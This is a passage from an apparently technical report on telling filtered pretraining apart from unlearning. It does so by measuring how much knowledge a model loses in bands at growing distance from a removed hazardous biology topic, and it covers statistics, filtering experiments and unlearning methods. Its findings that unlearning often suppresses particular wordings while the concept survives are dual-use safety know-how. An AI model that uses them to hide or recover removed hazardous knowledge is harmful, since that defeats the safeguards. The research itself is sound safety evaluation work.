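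| Tested model knows | Its guesses | Its score | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Even | 70.0% | 0.0 |
| 60% | Always A | 64.1% | 5.9 |
| 60% | Always C | 77.6% | −7.6 |
| 46% | Always C | 69.8% | 0.2 |

In the second case, the model has lost no knowledge, but its score suggests a loss of six points. In the last, it has lost nearly a quarter of what the reference model knows, yet the delta is almost zero. The distortion grows with the number of questions the model has to guess. Always guessing C adds about 2 points if the model knows 90% of the answers and 17 points if it knows 10%. A preference for C would therefore make the drop in scores around the target topic look smaller, and a preference for A or D would make it look larger.

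Language models often prefer particular answer letters in multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models and traced these preferences mainly to the probability a model assigns to each letter before considering the options. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* picked the first letter about 95% of the time.

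A damaged model will probably also depend more on the order of the options than its reference does, because it has lost knowledge. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) put the same questions to 41 models with the options in different orders. The less accurate a model was, the more often its choice changed with the order, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

There is less evidence that unlearning creates a preference for one letter. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, to WMDP-Bio. The original model chose it 12% of the time, and two unlearned versions chose it 94% and 63% of the time. In the second version, choices among the original four options stayed fairly even. The experiment ranked options by their text, which could hide a preference for a letter.

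It is easy to correct for a model's preference for certain answer letters. If the tester shuffles the options, each letter is correct about a quarter of the time, so a model with any fixed preference scores about 25% on the questions it guesses. To make this exact, the tester can ask each question four times, moving every option along one place each time, and average the results. The tester has to drop questions with options that refer to other letters, such as "Both A and C". Rotation also provides the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order. Ok and colleagues found that flips are most common when the model's two leading options are close in probability. A higher flip rate near the target therefore suggests guessing, and the tester can measure it without the answer key. A low flip rate doesn't prove knowledge, since a model can choose the same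 wrong answer every time.

### How many questions each band needs

Even a fair set of questions is only a sample of those the tester could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 1,800, each model's standard error is 1.08 points. The standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate questions is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 1.53 points here. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, or 7,200 per band for each model.

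A test with a 3-point margin detects a real 3-point loss only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the loss has to be about 4.3 points.

*Pairing* improves on this at no cost. If both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question, and the variation in difficulty that they share drops out:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 3-point margin to 2.1. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 real exam questions, and pairing cut the standard error of a difference from 1.57 points to 1.28. A model and its own unlearned version probably agree more closely than those six did, at least far from the target topic. An outsider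 who uses a peer model as the reference will gain less from pairing.

*Clustering*, by contrast, widens the margin of error. RippleBench has five questions per article, and a model that has lost a subject is likely to fail several of the five, so 1,800 questions from 360 articles provide less information than 1,800 independent questions. With equal clusters of size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. If ρ is 0.2, five questions per article widen a 3-point margin to 4 points. If the model always got all five questions right or all five wrong, the margin would be 6.7 points, the same as with only 360 independent questions.

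Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error 10% larger on one reading test and three times as large on another. According to a study by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To avoid this, the tester can ask one question per article or use a formula that treats each article as a unit. The four rotations of a question also count as one observation.

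Each extra band adds another chance of a false alarm. With four independent bands and no real loss anywhere, the chance that at least one delta falls outside its 95% margin is about 19%. Mandujano Reyes found that 5 of 15 comparisons between models looked significant before a correction for multiple tests, but only 3 did afterwards. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of bands, which for four bands widens a 3-point margin to 3.8 points. This is another reason to prefer a few broad bands to dozens of narrow ones. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that handles clusters, multiple tests and the choice of sample size.

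### An invented example

Suppose a tester has 1,800 independent questions in each of four bands, and a reference model identical to the tested one except that the topic was not removed. All the scores here are invented. The margins of error are calculated as if the two models' results were unpaired.

| Band | Reference score | Tested score | Delta | 95% margin | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
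| Background | 80 | 80 | 0 | ±2.6 | No |
| Prerequisite | 75 | 73 | 2 | ±2.9 | No |
| Adjacent | 70 | 62 | 8 | ±3.1 | Yes |
| Target | 65 | 32 | 33 | ±3.1 | Yes |

The tested model's raw scores fall by 18 points from background to adjacent facts. The reference model's fall by 10, so harder questions account for more than half of the drop. The adjacent delta of 8 points is still a clear loss. It would remain outside the margin after the correction for four bands, or if the questions came in groups of five that the model always got all right or all wrong, but not if both applied.

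The prerequisite result is ambiguous because its interval runs from about −1 to 5 points, so the model may have lost nothing or a noticeable amount. Pairing the two models' answers by question could resolve this. Suppose 6% of the questions are answered correctly only by the reference, and 4% only by the tested model. The delta is still 2 points, but the margin shrinks to 1.5, so the loss is distinguishable from zero. If the shares were 12% and 10%, the margin would be 2.2 and the loss would not be distinguishable from zero. Without pairing, the tester would need about 3,700 questions to bring the margin down to 2 points.

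To claim that a band is intact, the tester should set a limit beforehand on how large a loss counts as negligible, then check that the delta's whole interval lies within it. A delta that is indistinguishable from zero isn't enough. With a limit of 3 points, the background band passes and the prerequisite band doesn't.

Deltas also depend on how much the reference model knew. Guessing scores 25%, and the reference model scores 40 points above that on the target and 45 points above it on adjacent facts. Dividing each delta by the reference model's margin above chance shows that the tested model has lost about 83% of the measurable knowledge of the target, 18% of the adjacent knowledge and 4% of the prerequisite knowledge. Plotting these percentages beside the raw deltas keeps a band from looking undamaged just because the reference model knew little about it.

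The margins cover only chance variation in which questions the tester asked. If the reference were instead a peer model that scored 5 points higher on adjacent facts than the tested model would have without the removal, the true loss on those facts would be 3 points, not 8. Asking more questions would not reveal the mistake.

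## What filtered pretraining does to neighbouring knowledge

A filter can weaken a model's knowledge of a fact only by removing documents that teach it, so the damage depends on how many of those documents it removes. A virology filter would remove nearly every document on the reverse genetics of influenza, perhaps half of those on flu drugs, and very few of those on protein synthesis. The damage should shrink in the same order, and much faster than the share of documents removed, because a model that loses half its sources for a fact can still learn it from the rest.

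### From missing documents to lost points

Suppose a model's accuracy on a fact rises with the logarithm of the number of training documents that teach it:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of documents, b is the number of points the model gains each time n grows tenfold, and a sets the starting level. A filter that removes a share s of the documents leaves n(1 − s). Subtracting the accuracy after filtering from the accuracy before it gives

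loss = −b × log₁₀(1 − s)

Both a and n cancel out, so under this rule the loss depends only on the share removed. The table uses 10 points for b, a round figure for illustration.

| Facts | Share of documents removed | Predicted loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 98% | 17.0 |
| Closely adjacent | 50% | 3.0 |
| Prerequisite, or more loosely adjacent | 10% | 0.5 |
| Background | 0% | 0.0 |

Removing half the documents lowers scores by less than a fifth as much as removing 98% of them. With a 3-point margin of error, which takes about 1,800 questions per band, a tester would detect the loss in the adjacent band only about half the time and would almost always miss the half-point loss. Reducing the margin to half a point would take 36 times as many questions, or about 65,000 per band. A filter can therefore remove some documents from every neighbouring subject, as the starting hypothesis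 predicts, and still produce scores that appear to drop only on the removed topic.

The straight line can't hold at either end. Scores rarely fall much below guessing, even where the line predicts they will, and accuracy must level off for facts the model already gets right nearly every time, such as the basics of protein synthesis. Rare adjacent facts are more vulnerable because a filter may remove a much larger share of the documents that mention them. If it removed 90% of those documents, the line would predict a 10-point drop in accuracy.

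### Hazardous biology removed from web text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The main stage used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the final stage used 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific and instructional material. They built a blocklist by having another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. "Pathogen" is one of them, so the filter might also drop a news story about contaminated food. It discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage.

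Most of that text was probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that the filter has 98% recall and 44% precision, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is not hazardous. The harmless share may have been even larger on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used a second-stage classifier whose examples of text to keep included general biology papers. When they discarded only documents that this classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, the filter removed 0.94% of the main-stage documents. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine of the documents flagged by the blocklist as more likely harmless than not.

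A filter this blunt should remove some material on neighbouring subjects, if any filter does. The researchers tried four combinations of the blocklist alone and the blocklist followed by the classifier, which they usually set to discard anything with more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. The table gives the results in per cent. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

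| Main-stage filter | Final-stage filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 48.86 |

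The filters reduced knowledge of the target topic. With the blocklist in both stages, the cloze score fell by 12 points to the level of guessing, and the robust multiple-choice score fell by almost 8 points but stayed about 10 above guessing. The same model lost 1.7 points on MMLU.

That small MMLU loss could reflect a slight general weakness or a severe local gradient. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a drop of 1.7 points in every subject would produce it, but so would a drop of 24 points in the four biological subjects with no change in the other 53. Both models with only the blocklist in the final stage lost between 1.7 and 1.8 points, while the two with the classifier in that stage lost 0.1 and 1.0. This is what one would expect if the blocklist had removed useful science in the final stage, where science was most plentiful.

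The LAMBADA column is a reason not to rely on that hint. LAMBADA tests finishing a passage, which none of the filters targeted, yet the scores range from 47% to 54%, and a filtered model has the highest. Chance differences between training runs, or the changed mixture of text, can evidently move an unrelated score by 7 points, so a difference of one or two points on MMLU is weak evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately, and those scores would be a more direct test of neighbouring knowledge. They describe the effects of filtering on general capabilities as minor, but they report no apparent net degradation only for capabilities outside biology. A modest loss would have been hard to detect anyway, because the two exams have about 450 questions in total, which gives an unpaired margin of about 6.5 points when scores are near 50%. The exams also cover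 standard textbook biology, which many harmless documents teach. By the document-count rule, a filter would need to remove more than three quarters of those documents to cause a loss of 6.5 points.

### How replacement text hides a gradient

Developers who filter pretraining data usually want to train on as much text as before, so they replace what they remove. The replacement can offset some of the knowledge lost in neighbouring subjects, and did so in two ways in these models.

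One was that some remaining documents were repeated. If the discarded documents were of average length, removing 8.42% of the text and filling the gap from the rest means the model sees everything that remains about 9% more often. Under the document-count rule, if repeated text is as useful as new text, this raises the score on every surviving fact by 0.4 points. Compared with the unfiltered model, the score would then be only 0.1 points lower on a fact that lost 10% of its documents, and 0.4 points higher on background facts. The effect of repetition is probably smaller than this, but in the same direction.

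The other replacement was more selective. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in the final stage, they removed 4.96% of the documents and, to keep a similar amount of science in the mixture, replaced them with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had judged safe. Each replacement contained at least two terms from the hazardous papers, so these documents roughly fit the definition of documents about adjacent facts.

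Suppose 1,000 documents in the final stage explain how oseltamivir works, and the filter drops 300 of them. Without replacements, the rule predicts a loss of 1.5 points. If the replacement text includes 300 other documents on the drug, the loss disappears. If it includes 500, the filtered model trains on 1,200 documents about the drug and should do slightly better than the unfiltered one. The results fit this account, though they can't confirm it. The model with the blocklist in the main stage and the classifier in the final stage scored 9 points below the unfiltered model on the robust questions, the largest drop of the four, but only 0.1 points below it on MMLU.

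A commercial developer has reason to replace the text it filters out with harmless biology, since customers want help with vaccines and immunology. If a tester finds that the model still knows these subjects, the replacement text may be why, so the tester can't assume that the filter was precise or that there was no filter.

### Medicine removed, biology kept

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a large collection of educational web pages and chose biology as the closely related subject to preserve. They also tested more distant subjects, including other sciences and non-scientific subjects. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and only the largest did well enough on multiple-choice exams for the scores to mean much.

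In those models, filtering reduced accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American, to about chance. Token filtering slightly reduced the MMLU biology score and had no effect on the other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. The losses shrink in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the biology loss is small enough that Rathi and Radford also describe the retained subjects as showing no noticeable degradation.

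Part of the biology loss may come from text the filter removed on purpose, rather than from spillover. The definition of medicine used for filtering includes human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics, but leaves out non-medical genetics and biochemistry, animal behaviour and public health. A biology exam is likely to have questions on the organs and the immune system, which fall within that definition.

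The exams did not distinguish between the two kinds of filter near the target. The document-filtered model kept more medical knowledge than the token-filtered ones on some tests, but did about equally well on the retained subjects. Rathi and Radford therefore compared loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They trained models with 521 million weights at filter settings that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measured the loss on medical articles and biology preprints. At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered ones.

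Document filtering is imprecise because many documents mix medical and non-medical text. By a classifier's count, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a small amount of medical text, such as a passing mention of a disease in an article about something else. The document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It therefore discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text, while leaving medical passages from unflagged documents in the training data. A token filter can remove those passages and keep the non-medical half of the flagged documents.

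A token filter that replaces medical words with a marker still disturbs the text it keeps, because the surrounding sentences become less coherent. Rathi and Radford also tested a less disruptive version, in which the model reads the medical words but is not trained to predict them.

The token filter also removed far more of the target. A filtered model's slowdown is how many times more computing power it used than an unfiltered model that reached the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a free-form answer about food poisoning, *Salmonella* and undercooked meat, which is wrong in detail but in the right area. A token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

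The more thorough method also did less damage to biology, which counts against the idea that filtering leaves a graded loss of neighbouring knowledge. A good token filter leaves something much closer to a sharp gap, though a developer can still create a gradient by setting the filter's threshold low. When Rathi and Radford filtered more aggressively, medical loss rose further, but performance declined in general. The steepness of the gradient depends at least as much on where the developer sets the threshold as on the decision to filter.

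### Biology removed from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* gives the clearest view of a gradient in text. The models were small, with 254 million weights. The researchers used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to assign each article its highest-scoring category. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, and the strict filter also removed the three neighbouring categories. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones saw more of the remaining text.

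The researchers set aside 5,000 articles from each category and measured the loss on them, averaged over three training runs. A filtered model may assign unreasonably low probabilities to words it has hardly seen, which would inflate its loss. To limit this, the researchers first fitted a correction for how likely each token is overall.

They then converted each loss into a *compute penalty*. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

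loss = α × C^(−β)

to each group of test articles, where C is the amount of computing used in training. The curve tells them how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. A penalty of 7% means that it would need 7% less than the full amount. A negative penalty means that the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
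|---|---|---|
| Biology | about 95% | about 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% |

The evidence of spillover is in the weak-filter column. The weak filter left in the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, but the model still became worse at predicting such articles, presumably because biology articles had taught it things that help with them. It improved on distant subjects, which the researchers attribute to the extra general text that replaced the removed articles. A general weakness in the model could not explain why it got worse on neighbouring subjects but better on distant ones. The 67% in the strict column comes mostly from direct removal rather than spillover.

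This is better evidence of a gradient than the other two experiments on text, because the unfiltered model is an exact reference, the near and far groups each contain thousands of articles, and the weak filter left the neighbouring categories alone. The researchers also repeated the experiment with military topics as the target and history, biography and transport as the neighbours, and found very similar trends.

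The gradient is still very steep near the target. The penalty scale makes small differences in loss look large, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. If β is 0.1 for every group, again only for illustration, a 7% penalty corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.7%, and a 95% penalty to a rise of about 35%. The damage to biology is then nearly 50 times the damage to its neighbours, and on an ordinary ripple curve the point for the neighbours would be barely above zero.

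Two features of the experiment make the spillover look smaller than it was. First, the neighbouring subjects also received extra training from the replacement text. If the distant subjects show how much this helped, the fairer comparison is between their −10% and the neighbouring subjects' 7%, which on the same assumption more than doubles the relative rise in loss to about 1.7%. This correction is rough, since removing 3.7% of the tokens makes room for only about 4% more text, and a 10% gain seems large for that. Second, the filter missed some biology in articles from other categories, and the researchers expect that a perfect filter would have done more harm to related subjects.

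The 7% is also an average over three subjects. The loss may be concentrated in medicine, which overlaps with biology more than earth science does, but we can't tell from the average.

A tester also can't work out from loss how the model's answers would change, because loss is averaged over every token in an article, including grammar, names and dates. A rise of 0.7% could mean that the model predicts a few technical terms slightly less well but still knows every fact it knew before. It could equally mean that the model has lost a handful of facts completely and is otherwise unchanged. The second would show up as wrong answers on an exam, while the first might not. The researchers acknowledge that their models were too small to settle the question with a test such as WMDP, and they warn that loss may not reflect performance on practical tasks.

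The practical advantage of loss is that it is measured at every token, so it can reveal a difference far too small for a few hundred exam questions to detect. Anyone with the weights of an open model can measure loss on held-out articles at several distances from the suspected topic. If a closed product returns only finished text, the tester has to use questions, which have wide margins of error.

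### Viral proteins removed, family by family

In all three experiments on text, the filter's errors are hard to separate from the effects of a topic being spread across documents. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked with data that is much easier to separate. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as a text model learns to predict words. Each training example is a single protein, so material about different viruses is never mixed within an example, and a public database lists the organism each protein comes from.

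The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights and were trained on about 50 million proteins. Four nested filters removed proteins from the collection: those from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the collection), those from virus families that infect any animal, plant or other organism with complex cells (0.26%), all viral proteins (0.88%), and all viral proteins plus their close relatives in other organisms (4.8%).

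The two narrowest filters remove some virus families and leave others, so they directly test the effect on near neighbours. In models with 650 million weights, the loss rose mainly on the removed families, and Maiwald and colleagues found little general effect on the rest. The loss also seemed to rise on some retained families, but the largest of these increases were in families with few test proteins, where the averages are unreliable. For more distant neighbours, the effect was small. Removing all viruses changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, while it raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.125 nats at 650 million weights. (A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms.)

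Filtering here caused a sharp drop in knowledge at the boundary of the removed data. Each training example covered only one subject, which suggests that much of the gradual decline seen with filtered text comes from documents that cover several. Learning about one virus family may also help a model less with another than learning biology helps it with medicine, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It used only one model for each combination of size and filter, and it measured predictions about proteins, which may behave differently from facts in a language model.

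Removing all viruses raised the loss by very different amounts on different groups of them. It rose by 0.361 nats on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, by 0.070 on those from listed pathogens, and by only 0.008 on those from influenza A. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the increase, and their proteins were the ones the unfiltered model predicted best. Across virus families, the loss tended to rise more for those the unfiltered model predicted well, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude at the two largest sizes. A tester who asked only about influenza A would have found almost no increase and might have concluded that nothing had been filtered, because even the unfiltered model knew too little about influenza A for the removal to show.

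The widest filter also removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins because they resembled viral ones. Compared with removing viruses alone, this raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.036 nats in the 650-million-weight model and by 0.086 in the largest. The models had evidently learned something about viruses from the similar proteins. A developer who wants a thorough removal therefore has a reason to filter neighbouring material too, which in a language model would deliberately create a gradient of knowledge around the topic.

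On non-viral proteins as a whole, even the widest filter changed the loss by no more than 0.006 nats. That average could hide harm to the close relatives, which make up about 4% of the non-viral collection. If the test sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins contained the same proportion, a rise of 0.15 nats on the close relatives alone would raise the average by only 0.006. That rise would be larger than the one on viral proteins from removing all viruses. Steady general scores reported for any language model could hide local harm in the same way.

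The effects of filtering also depend on model size. The extra loss on viral proteins after removing all viruses grew from 0.006 nats in the smallest model to 0.173 in the largest, while filtering barely changed the loss on non-viral proteins at any size. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering did more damage to medical knowledge as their models grew. If both trends continue, filtering should leave a deeper and more sharply defined gap in knowledge in a large commercial model than in any of the models studied. But Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through the filter. The largest model in the four studies had 6.9 billion weights, and none of the studies shows where such a reversal would begin.

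## What unlearning does to neighbouring knowledge

The harm unlearning does to a neighbouring fact depends on how much of the network the fact shares with the target topic and on what the developer does to protect that fact.

### Representation misdirection

Several of the studies below test representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which comes from Li and colleagues' work on WMDP. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to reduce two losses there:

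L(forget) = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

L(retain) = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

Here h(t) stands for the activations in the model being changed, and h₀(t) for those in a frozen copy of the original. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. Training minimises L(forget) + α · L(retain), where α again weights the retain loss.

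The forget loss reaches zero when every token of hazardous text produces the same meaningless activations. The retain loss is zero when harmless text produces exactly the same activations as before unlearning. In the first version of the method, called CUT, Li and colleagues computed the direction of the meaningless activations by comparing prompts that called the model a novice in the subject with prompts that called it an expert. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that RMU keeps the same retain loss but uses a random direction, which the developer chooses in advance.

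The results depend heavily on the choice of forget and retain sets. For biology, Li and colleagues' forget set was the research papers used as sources for WMDP-Bio, and their retain set was Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also put together a retain set of biology texts, but left it out because text similar to the forget set risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned, and unlearning worked better when the two sets were clearly different.

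Unlearning with CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, but reduced its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Yi-34B's scores fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on WMDP-Bio and from 72.9% to 69.0% on MMLU. Zephyr retained its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues considered the virology loss a fault and suggested that a retain set of biology texts might make unlearning more precise.

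### Why the damage spreads

RMU changes weights in only three layers, but those weights process all text. If a sentence about a vaccine produces activations similar to those from a paper on engineered viruses, a weight change that shifts the paper's activations will also shift the sentence's, unless the retain loss prevents this.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out how this happens in a much simpler model, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. To unlearn one example, x_f, they used gradient ascent, which trains the model to get that example wrong. Each step changes the weights only in the direction of x_f, so the prediction for another example, x_q, moves in proportion to its overlap with x_f. The average extra error on x_q is roughly

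excess loss = k × (x_q · x_f)²

where k depends on the number and size of the steps but not on x_q. If every example has length 1, the overlap is the cosine similarity. An example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one then has an excess loss of 0.81k, one at 0.5 has 0.25k, and one at 0.1 has 0.01k. The damage fades smoothly and has no edge.

Dolgova and Stich measure this excess against a model retrained from scratch without the deleted example, which is equivalent to filtered pretraining. The formula therefore describes harm that unlearning does to neighbours but filtering would not. This is nearly the opposite of the starting hypothesis, which was that filtering would weaken neighbouring knowledge and unlearning would leave it intact.

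The researchers found a similar effect in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. They used several methods to make it unlearn half of its training pictures of couches, then tested it on new ones. A network retrained without the deleted pictures recognised 49.6% of the new couches, compared with 31.0% after unlearning by gradient ascent. Influence unlearning, another method, left the network recognising 32.0%, although its accuracy over all classes was within one percentage point of the retrained network's. Some methods avoided this loss. After training with random labels on the deleted pictures, the network recognised 50.2% of the new couches.

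Similarity in meaning only roughly predicts which neighbouring knowledge unlearning will damage. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forget some of the private details in a collection of company emails, then measured how much it also forgot of the rest. This forgetting correlated strongly with the similarity of two details' gradients (r = 0.73), meaning that training on either would change the weights in a similar way. It correlated weakly with the similarity of their activations (0.36) and not at all with who had emailed whom (−0.04). Meaning may matter more in biology, where facts have more logical links to each other than phone numbers and addresses do.

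An unlearned model's answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. *RA²* (2026) reports that models unlearned on WMDP can keep their MMLU scores but fail a harmless task when the prompt mentions something close to the removed topic. A model may therefore answer a question about vaccine storage correctly, but fail when the question also names a dangerous virus. A tester who saw only the second answer would wrongly record that the model had lost the fact.

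### What the retain set protects

The retain loss protects the text it covers, but that protection may not extend to similar text outside the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove a version of this for unlearning with random labels. In the theoretical limit, training on all the retained data makes the model agree again with one retrained without the deleted data on every retained example, but not on new examples that overlap with the deleted ones. By analogy, a retain set with twenty articles on vaccines would protect the facts in those articles more reliably than vaccine facts from other sources.

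*What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling the retain examples closest to the forget set more often, because performance on them falls the most. Doing this well will leave less damage for a tester to find. Li and colleagues used only Wikitext as retain data, which leaves most specialist biology unprotected.

### Eight methods on one model

Rinberg and colleagues used RippleBench, their set of questions arranged by distance from WMDP-Bio's topics, to test eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using models that other researchers had unlearned and released. The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance. All eight unlearned models lost the most accuracy near the target, and nearly all recovered further away.

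The methods differed in how far the loss reached. These are the five for which the paper describes the outer part of the curve:

| Method | How it works | Accuracy away from the target |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | Recovers smoothly |
| RR | Turns activations on the topic towards unrelated directions | Close to the original model |
| PB&J | Removes the topic's directions from the activations | Close to the original model |
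| TAR | Trains the model to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge | Steep loss that persists at all distances |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | Steep loss that persists at all distances |

The other three were RMU, a version of RMU strengthened by adversarial training, and RepNoise, which makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise.

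All eight methods damaged knowledge outside the target topic, which contradicts the simple claim that suppression affects only that topic. Most left the kind of graded loss that the starting hypothesis attributed to filtering, so a tester who sees accuracy recover gradually with distance from the topic can't rule out unlearning.

It is less certain how gradual the recovery is. RippleBench counts articles repeatedly, at their distances from different seed topics, which could make even an abrupt recovery look gradual. This repeated counting can't explain much of the loss at the far end, since RR and PB&J score close to the original model there, but it may exaggerate the slope nearer the target. Other experiments without this flaw also show damage to neighbouring knowledge, though none maps the curve in as much detail.

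The persistent losses under TAR and GradDiff suggest that these methods also weakened the model generally, though part of the loss may come from RippleBench's correct answers being unevenly spread across the answer letters. A tester should subtract the loss on background facts before interpreting the rest of the curve.

The curve also changes during unlearning. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight successive checkpoints, or saved copies, for each method. RMU's accuracy fell steadily. ELM's dropped sharply and then partly recovered, and GradDiff's also fell and partly recovered. Across the methods, stronger forgetting near the target tended to go with larger losses far from it. Two developers could therefore use the same method and get different curves because one stopped earlier. A tester should compare curves only between models that have lost a similar amount of the target topic.

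### The gap between exam questions and their neighbours

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did far worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on RippleBench's questions about the nearest topics. Performance suffered much less even on questions about the same topic that were written differently. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think current methods suppress particular wordings but leave most of the underlying concept in place, so an evaluator who looks only at WMDP will overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

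If that were right, unlearning would after all leave something like a sharply bounded gap in the model's knowledge, but the gap would cover a set of exam questions instead of a subject. Several other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation for the gap between WMDP-Bio and RippleBench results is that the questions come from different sources. Experts wrote WMDP-Bio to test knowledge that could help someone develop a weapon, whereas a language model wrote RippleBench's questions from short lists of facts in Wikipedia articles. A question about the history of smallpox and a question about reconstructing a virus may share a topic but test very different knowledge. The forget set consists of research papers, so unlearning should damage the second kind of knowledge more. The gap would then reflect the kind of knowledge the developer targeted, with little effect from the wording of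 the questions.

Differences in question difficulty could add to the gap. If the original model already scored 15 points lower on WMDP-Bio than on the neighbouring questions, a comparison of the unlearned model's raw scores would include those 15 points. Rinberg and colleagues argue that their study with paid workers rules out an artefact, because question quality did not change with distance. But in that part of the study, the workers answered only questions generated by RippleBench's method. Some were on school-level topics, and the rest were biology questions that a language model had rated easy. The result shows that RippleBench is internally consistent, but not how its questions compare with WMDP's.

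Double meanings are a weaker explanation. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that words such as "mole", which means one thing in chemistry and another in zoology, can cause unrelated facts to be counted as neighbours, and these would survive unlearning. However, they found surprising neighbours in fewer than 1% of cases. Even if the true neighbours had lost 40 points and the false ones none, a 1% share of false neighbours would change the average by only 0.4 points.

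The choice of distance scale matters more. The gap is much smaller when Rinberg and colleagues plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank. Every seed topic has an article at rank 1, however poor the match, so the first point on the rank scale mixes very close neighbours with fairly distant ones. The nearest band on the similarity scale contains only close articles, and accuracy there is lower. Part of the gap therefore comes from counting loosely related articles as immediate neighbours, but a smaller gap remains for most methods.

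Two facts suggest that models forget more than particular questions. Li and colleagues deliberately designed their method without access to the WMDP questions and trained on the source papers instead. Their unlearned models also scored about as low on the 122 withheld questions as on the public ones, so suppression had spread to unseen questions from the same experts on the same kind of material. That test used CUT, and the other methods may have narrower effects.

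Most likely, unlearning affects specialist research knowledge more than encyclopaedic facts on the same topic, and mismatched questions exaggerate the difference. A researcher could separate these effects by rewording the WMDP questions and having experts write new ones on the same topics. If accuracy recovered on the reworded questions, the model would have forgotten only the wording. If accuracy stayed low on both sets but high on Wikipedia questions, the model would have lost the specialist knowledge itself.

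A tester shouldn't use WMDP-Bio for the target band and RippleBench for the other bands. The change of source would create a sharp difference in scores between the target band and the rest in almost any model that had lost specialist virology, including one trained on filtered data.

### Knowledge holes

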